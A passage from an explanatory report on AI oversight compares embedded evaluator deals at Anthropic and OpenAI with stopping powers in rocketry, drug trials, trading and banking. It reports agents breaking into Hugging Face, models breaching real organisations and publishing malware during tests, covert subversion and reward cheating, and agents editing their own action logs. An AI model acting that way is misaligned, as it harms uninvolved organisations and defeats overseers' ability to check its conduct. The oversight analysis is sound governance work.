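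AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risks stands to lose its own money, so it has a reason to assess them properly. Freedman and Hadfield see a difficulty with starting there, because insurers do not yet have the trusted independent assessments they need to judge catastrophic risk. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has no more reason to prevent a disaster costing a hundred times its capital than one that would just bankrupt it.

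## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent observers evaluate its most powerful models from inside the company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access. Both made these commitments before Congress had decided who should check AI companies.

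An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access to its internal systems, but belongs to another organisation. The furniture company's outside firm would be one if it worked in the accounts office and could read the invoice agent's log, instead of sending test invoices to see which ones the agent paid. Inside access makes a larger difference at an AI company, because someone who can only use a released model learns little about how the company trained it, what the company's monitoring caught, or what its unreleased models do.

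By the end of November, both companies had agreements. Each company chose its own evaluators, and none of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop anything.

### Six people from METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

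Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits to the evaluators. Anthropic worries that they could leak details of the architecture because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The six evaluators also keep their work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR who can check the team's conclusions against the evidence.

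Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to redact information that falls into narrow categories set in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted information. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought a large say over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

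METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and would need that approval to tell the public about even a serious error. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review.

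### The evaluator that Anthropic pays

Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models and red-team them (deliberately try to make them misbehave). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

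Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a partnership in December 2025, under which they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude and to design new AI products for Accenture's clients. Accenture therefore earns money by helping companies adopt the model that Faculty evaluates. If Faculty found Claude unsafe, Accenture's clients would have a reason not to buy.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture does not appear to meet the condition on other commercial business. The partnership is also in tension with Anthropic's own list of requirements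 for evaluators of advanced models, which includes financial and operational independence from the company under evaluation.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that Accenture's fee depends on what it finds. A firm of its size also has a reputation to protect, though the same was true of Arthur Andersen, and that did not prevent its audit failures at Enron. Faculty's work is at an early stage, and it has less access and narrower publication rights than METR, so Anthropic could still use Faculty's testing only internally and rely on unpaid evaluators for public assurance.

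### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task.

Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), lists four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will see selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

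METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when the things it tries work, so it can also teach the model to cheat. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

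The nonprofit research lab Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected internal tests, and many transcripts from past runs. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

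Goodfire, whose researchers study what happens inside a model as it works, has a different role. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well be useful, but if OpenAI later asked Goodfire to judge a model it had helped debug, Goodfire would be reviewing its own work.

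The table sets the two companies' terms side by side.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic pays Accenture | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Who chooses the evaluators | Anthropic chooses the organisations | OpenAI chooses the organisations and must approve each person Transluce sends |
| What they can see | METR: roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models and records, different for each evaluator |
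| Whom they may talk to | METR: staff may treat the team as colleagues | Apollo and Transluce: staff whom OpenAI selects or approves |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions in narrow categories; SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, subject to redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Where disputes go | METR can criticise a redaction in public | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
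| Power to stop anything | None announced | None announced |

### Statements that need the company's confirmation

Apollo has agreed not to publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo can report this if the system's logs show the gap or if OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

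There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be wrong, especially about systems that another team runs, and a published rumour would be hard to retract. But employees' statements are most valuable where the written record is missing, and in those cases Apollo would depend on OpenAI to confirm them. An engineer who expects the company to review a statement may also prefer to stay silent. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo can speak to, so Apollo may never meet the engineer who knows what is missing from the record.

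Transluce's agreement has a different restriction. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will read them. The public will learn only about models already on sale. A company's internal models are often more powerful than its released ones, so the restriction covers some of the results outsiders have most reason to want.

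### Employee-level access, as promised and as delivered

Altman's September promise was a response to Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but OpenAI's terms fall short of that pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each evaluator.

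OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and promises further embedded work later. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says the access gives assessors what they need to work independently and to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". It also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz accepts that the terms may satisfy the accord, but the announcement leaves out Altman's pledge, and he takes this as a sign that OpenAI is walking the pledge back.

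He is still glad that the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to agree to them, and they improve on what came before. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, each had one researcher at OpenAI to test its system for monitoring agents. The two had deep access to code and documents, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Apollo and Transluce can both say how redactions affected their conclusions.

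Some of OpenAI's conditions would be reasonable under any arrangement. It screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and a company could not reasonably give its training code to someone about to join a competitor. OpenAI's control over interviews and requests for more access is harder to defend, because it could use that control to keep an evaluator from finding a problem without removing anything from the report.

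### What a redaction takes away

A redaction can mislead even when every remaining sentence is true. Suppose the outside firm reports to the furniture company's bank that the invoice agent paid 980 of 1,000 test invoices correctly, but the company removes a paragraph explaining that all 20 errors sent money to newly changed accounts. The bank would assume the errors were ordinary mistakes. If the firm is allowed to say that the company removed something important, the bank can at least ask what was removed.

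Evaluators have gained this right gradually. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from an earlier pilot in which several developers approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose. Under the newer terms, the company can still remove evidence, but it can no longer assume that readers won't notice. Apollo's terms add that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is useful, but unfavourable findings will often rest on confidential evidence, which OpenAI may redact.

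Redactions can remove important findings from an outside evaluator's report, as happened with METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down. METR told readers that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted".

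Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions, since an account of what limits its research would help its competitors. But a reader who wants to know whether the acceleration will continue has to trust METR's conclusion. When a company redacts more, readers have less evidence to check a report's conclusions against, so the report's value depends more on the evaluator's independence and competence.

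### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three attended every day, they had 18 working days between them, while Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 over four months.

METR's report, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A researcher would have had to read almost 3,900 a day to get through them all in 18 working days. The three researchers instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that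 these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

Investigators can measure this kind of error by reading a random sample themselves. If they read 300 messages and find that the reading agents misjudged none of them, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 700 messages out of 70,000. A sample can therefore support a general account of what the agents under investigation did, but it could easily leave out the one message that explains how the attack began. Reading agents built on models similar to the ones under investigation might also overlook the same things those models do.

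METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among its risk assessments, for which METR accepts no compensation, so the investigators had no fee to lose. Limited time, access and staff constrained the work, and an evaluator's independence does not remove those limits.

Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more time, but the number of evaluators is still small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He is right that six people will have to leave most of the material unread, so a system would not be proven safe just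 because they reported no problems with it. They could still establish that a particular problem exists, since one good example would be enough.

More evaluators would help, but few are available to hire. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so placing six at each of four companies would take nearly all of them. Money may be less of a constraint, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

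### When the test does the harm

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test at OpenAI. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One of the models published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems.

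The agents carried out these attacks, but the people who set up the tests had left them a way to reach real targets. An agent in a hacking test is told to break into a computer, and if the test environment is not properly isolated, the agent may follow its instructions and attack the wrong one. The organisations that were attacked had not agreed to take part and could not stop the test.

Embedding makes it harder to assign responsibility for a test's set-up, because two organisations share the work. METR's terms with OpenAI include experiments designed to draw out bad behaviour, and Transluce can use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. Suppose the furniture company's outside firm sends the invoice agent some forged invoices. The firm assumes that the company has replaced the bank connection with a dummy, the company assumes that the firm would have asked for one, and the agent pays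 the forger's account. Either could have prevented the payment by checking, so the agreement should make one of them responsible for the check. It should also say who can halt the test, and the evaluator should be able to do so even if it has no power over the company's systems.

Evaluators also have access that other people want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. Companies that restrict what evaluators can take out of the building therefore guard against a real danger, even if the restrictions are also convenient for the companies.

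### Who the evaluators depend on

METR is funded by donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule on donations would not settle that objection, since it covers employees and does not mention investors. But such ties give Anthropic less influence than a fee would, because Anthropic cannot withdraw a donor's money if it dislikes a report.

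Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw an evaluator's access. METR makes significant free use of AI companies' models, and no embedded evaluator can work without the company's cooperation. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI either, but the two plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating for that access while it writes its first report. That would put it in a similar position to the evaluators who, according to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, worry about being let back in.

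According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But the price also shows how much an evaluator might gain by staying on good terms with a company that could buy it, and the usual rules on fees would not cover that incentive.

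METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to let evaluators publish promptly, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. Anthropic's terms come fairly close to this. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets the request for openness about redactions. But OpenAI picks the staff Apollo interviews and must confirm their statements before Apollo can publish them, so the interviews fall short of the privacy METR requested.

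The evaluators have also begun to standardise what they disclose. Transluce will describe the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. A common format should make it easier to compare reports and notice when one company allows evaluators much less than another. It would also help if evaluators refused work under conditions below the minimum, because a company could then no longer get better terms by choosing a less demanding evaluator.

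## Who can stop the work in rocketry, drug trials, share trading and banking

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI cannot stop anything, but in four older fields somebody has that power, at least on paper.

| | Who can stop the work | What triggers a stop | What else the holder can do | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launches | A safety officer or, increasingly, a computer on the rocket | The rocket crosses a limit fixed before launch | Nothing; neither can steer | The regulator, after a mishap |
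| Drug trials | The sponsor, on the advice of a monitoring committee | Results cross a boundary set in advance, or the committee sees another reason | The committee can recommend changes to the trial | The sponsor, unless the regulator has put the trial on hold |
| Share trading | The broker | Orders exceed a preset limit | The broker also trades | The broker |
| Bank models | The bank's managers, after validators review the model | No fixed trigger | Validators can press for changes to the model | The bank's managers |

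### Rockets that a safety officer can destroy but not steer

At Cape Canaveral, US military safety staff followed each rocket from consoles near mission control. If a rocket went the wrong way, "they would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket", the base's chief of safety says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a safety officer had about 2.5 seconds to read the data and decide.

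Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight safety system that makes this decision on board. Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes NASA's prototype as a self-contained unit with its own processors and navigation sensors. It applies rules chosen by range safety officials. Because it does not rely on the guidance system, it can still detect when a guidance fault sends the rocket off course. It also needs fewer people and less equipment on the ground. The commander at the Cape estimated that a launch with a human officer used about 16 of the range's systems, compared with about five for an automated one.

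The FAA, which also certifies aircraft, licenses commercial launches under *14 CFR Part 450* (2021). An operator that relies on aborting the flight to protect the public must work out its safety limits before launch. The safety system must end the flight when valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, or when the tracking data are invalid and the rocket could go on to cross one. The limits must allow for the delay between the crossing and the explosion, and must not cause a rocket to be destroyed where the debris would endanger more people than letting it fly on. All US launch licensing has come under Part 450 since March 2026, according to the FAA (2026).

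On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship left its planned path, and such a system issued a destruct command without waiting for a person. The FAA (2023) wrote in a letter to SpaceX that the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the delay at about 40 seconds according to MyRGV's *SpaceX submits mishap report* (2023), and at nearly a minute according to Fortune (2023). A company that tests only whether its safety system gives the right order would miss a fault like this.

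SpaceX could not decide on its own to fly Starship again. Its investigation identified 63 corrective actions, and it needed the FAA to change its licence before the next launch. The FAA would first check that SpaceX had carried out the actions directly tied to public safety. When the agency closed the investigation in September, it warned that this did not mean launches could resume immediately. Starship flew again that November.

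### A committee that sees the results early

In a blinded drug trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The sponsor, usually the drug's maker, normally stays blind to the results too, because staff who knew the drug was doing better than the placebo might recruit or treat patients differently. But if the drug is killing people, someone has to notice before the trial ends.

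In a drug trial, the sponsor convenes a data monitoring committee of outside experts. Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials* notes that the committee is often the only group that sees unblinded results during the trial. The committee recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), and the sponsor decides.

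The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a data monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The FDA's newer advice for other trials, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), was still a non-binding draft in July 2026.

A committee that tests the data repeatedly can easily mistake chance for a real effect. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. If the committee tests the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result that meets that threshold, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. It would be 23% if the five tests were independent, but each test includes all the earlier data.

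Statisticians therefore set stopping boundaries before the trial begins. A boundary fixes how strong the evidence must be at each look, so that the risk of a false finding over the whole trial stays at 5%. The table gives the p-value that two common versions, named after their inventors, require for stopping. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the drug did nothing.

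| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall chance of a false finding | 14% | 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early but barely changes the threshold at the final analysis, so many trials use it for claims of benefit. Committees usually accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm. A boundary also helps a committee resist pressure from a sponsor who wants to carry on, because the sponsor agreed to it before anyone knew the results.

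The Women's Health Initiative, a large US government study, gave 16,608 women either hormone pills or a placebo. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 of the planned 8.5 years, its monitoring board recommended stopping. The breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for harm, and an overall index suggested that the risks outweighed the benefits. The sponsor, a government health institute, ended that part of the study. Because the institute had no product to sell, this was an easier test of the board's influence than a commercial trial would have been.

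A committee cannot keep a trial going either. The company behind CONVINCE, a trial of a blood pressure drug, closed it two years early for commercial reasons.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A broker connected to a stock exchange can send orders faster than anyone can read them. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 to make brokers check orders before they reach the market. The SEC's *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

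The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use another firm's software if that firm is independent of the customer. A customer that is losing money therefore can't raise its own limit. But a broker that trades for its own account sets its own limits.

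Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that on 1 August 2012 Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept buying and selling once the market opened. Knight lost over $460 million.

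Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails identifying the error, but they were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. At the average pace at which they grew, the account would have passed its limit within a second, and an automatic stop would not have required anyone to know the cause.

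Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code there too. According to the SEC, the firm needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight's reviewers had also not considered what would happen if the order router failed. A senior member of the business unit under review had to approve their work. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in live trading, and it responded with fixes for that particular problem. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

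Limits can also weaken after a firm sets them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body, warns about temporary increases that are never reversed and about letting a trading venue alone set a broker's thresholds. Rule 15c3-5 does not require anyone outside the broker to approve a restart.

### Bank validators and effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 US regulators asked banks, in guidance called SR 11-7, to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could find a model's weaknesses and get the model changed. The regulators said that validators should generally be people who had neither built nor used the model, and that their challenge would depend on their incentives, competence and influence.

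Trading losses at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 showed how a validator's approval can weaken a limit. That January, the bank's chief investment office pushed it over a limit on estimated daily trading losses. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and before the month ended its validators approved a new model, built by the office itself, that roughly halved the office's estimate. The model ran on spreadsheets updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The office kept adding to its positions, and the bank lost about $6 billion.

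The validators had no stake in the trades, but the traders needed an answer quickly. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the validators hurried under pressure from the office and may have overlooked flaws as a result.

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that they also withdrew, including a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

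The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge, which requires validators to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. But the guidance gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the validators' position in the organisation. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, though an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

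The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this exclusion for leaving banks to work out the problem themselves. A bank that lets an agent make payments therefore has to decide who may refuse to approve the agent, and how much weight that refusal carries.

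### Why a power to stop may go unused

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A person who has the right to decide but knows too little to use it has formal authority without real authority.

In their model, a boss has the right to choose a project and a subordinate can suggest one. The boss learns enough to choose with probability E, and the subordinate learns enough to make a suggestion with probability e. If the boss knows enough, she picks the project. If only the subordinate does, she accepts the subordinate's suggestion, because their interests overlap and some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.2 and e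 is 0.9, the boss makes the decision in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough and no project is chosen.

A reviewer at the furniture company who can properly check 40 payments a day has an E of 0.8 when 50 payments arrive, and 0.08 when 500 arrive. He has the same right to stop payments on both days, but on the second he will probably let the other 460 through. This is reasonable if 98% of payments are correct and he can't tell which are wrong. Aghion and Tirole likewise found that an overloaded boss gives up real authority to subordinates.

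In their model, close supervision also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. This loss of effort may matter less for an AI agent than for the people who maintain it.

Lack of information is only part of the explanation, since a reviewer whose bonus depends on the finance manager may approve a payment he knows is wrong.

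### Carrying these powers over to AI agents

Fixed triggers suit agents in one respect, because agents act too fast for a person to stop them in time. Suppose the furniture company's agents make 100 payments a minute at the end of the quarter. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to notice a problem, 1,000 payments will already have gone out. The gate could instead stop all payments once more than £10,000 has gone to recently changed accounts within an hour.

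That limit has to cover all the agents together. Forty agents with a limit of £5,000 each could together send £200,000 without any agent exceeding its limit. Knight had limits for some of its trading groups but no firm-wide limit that could block orders.

Deciding what the trigger should measure is harder. The FAA can cap the expected number of public casualties at 1 in 10,000 per launch because engineers can estimate where debris will fall and how many people will be there. No comparable calculation exists for an agent that misleads customers or quietly weakens a security setting. A company can set triggers on money sent or files deleted, but an agent could do a lot of harm without setting them off.

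Repeated looks are also a bigger problem for agents than for drugs, because a deployment has no planned last look. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each get exactly 2% of their payments wrong, which it considers acceptable. If it tests each agent's new payments every week at the 5% threshold, about ten agents will fail each week by chance. The company could limit each agent's chance of a false alarm to 2.5% in the first quarter and half as much in each later quarter, so that the total never exceeds 5%. But this makes later faults harder to catch, and agents can get worse when a supplier changes its invoices or a developer updates the model. If a halt delays payments by only an hour, the company may be better off accepting more false alarms.

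Direct information is easier to get about a payment than about most other work an agent does. The company could connect the gate to the bank's records, just as the flight safety system has its own sensors. It could also copy the FAA's rule on invalid tracking data by holding payments whenever that connection fails. Unlike a rocket, an agent may be able to edit the records of its actions and explain why it departed from its task. When people have AI read the agents' records, as the Hugging Face investigators did, the AI gains some of the real authority.

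The safety officers at Cape Canaveral worked for the government, so a launch company could not dismiss one for destroying its rocket. Part 450 requires the company to have its own safety official who can take concerns directly to the mission director, and the director must make sure they are addressed. This requirement does not protect the official's job. An SEC rule for derivatives dealers that predates Rule 15c3-5 refers to risk managers who are "independent from or senior to" the traders whose risks they manage. Knight's reviewers were neither independent from the traders nor senior to them.

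An automatic stop isn't subject to career pressure, but its owner can change its settings. The finance manager might raise the £10,000 limit before a busy week and leave it there. Someone outside her department should therefore control the limit, and any temporary increase should expire automatically.

Of the four fields, only rocketry clearly gives the restart decision to someone outside the organisation that wants to resume. The FAA can take months to decide because launches are rare, but a furniture company whose agents stop several times a day could not wait for an outsider each time. The company could let the reviewer clear ordinary halts and require a director's approval after a breach of the company-wide limit.

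The approval would have to cover the fault as well as the particular agent. A destroyed rocket cannot fly again, but the company can start a new copy of a halted agent in seconds, and the copy will have the same fault. Knight's repair made things worse because its servers were still connected to the market. A company should disconnect its agents before anyone tries to repair them, and have someone other than the repairer test the fix before the agents can pay anyone again.

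## Who can halt an AI training run, release or deployment

If the furniture company's directors lose confidence in the invoice agent, they can quickly disconnect it from the bank, but they cannot stop the underlying model's developer from selling the model to other companies or training a successor. At the largest developers, senior managers make those decisions, with advice from colleagues and some supervision by a board.

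### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

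A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the evidence before a release. It can recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose changes, but it cannot stop anything. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms and makes every final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under OpenAI's framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

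The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that the committee would have authority to delay launches over safety concerns, and the framework lets the board reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds allowed the release. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It is separate from management but still closely tied to the company, because at the restructuring the foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI and nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

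Under the framework's one seemingly automatic rule, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level and what the standard is. It can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

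Outside experts take part by invitation. OpenAI will have them test a model's abilities if it thinks the release warrants testing, and the advisory group may ask for independent opinions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, likewise says the company "may" seek outside input.

The advisers' position inside the company has also changed. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on extreme risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to CTech. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said this would integrate safety more deeply with research and model development. It might, because safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about problems sooner, but they may also end up reporting to managers who want the model finished. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four senior people in safety and ethics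 who had recently left.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the second version, in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether safeguards were good enough to proceed, and had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. On paper the officer had more power than OpenAI's advisers, because both had to approve the decision. But the officer was an employee, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so the officer who approved training also helped to lead the research.

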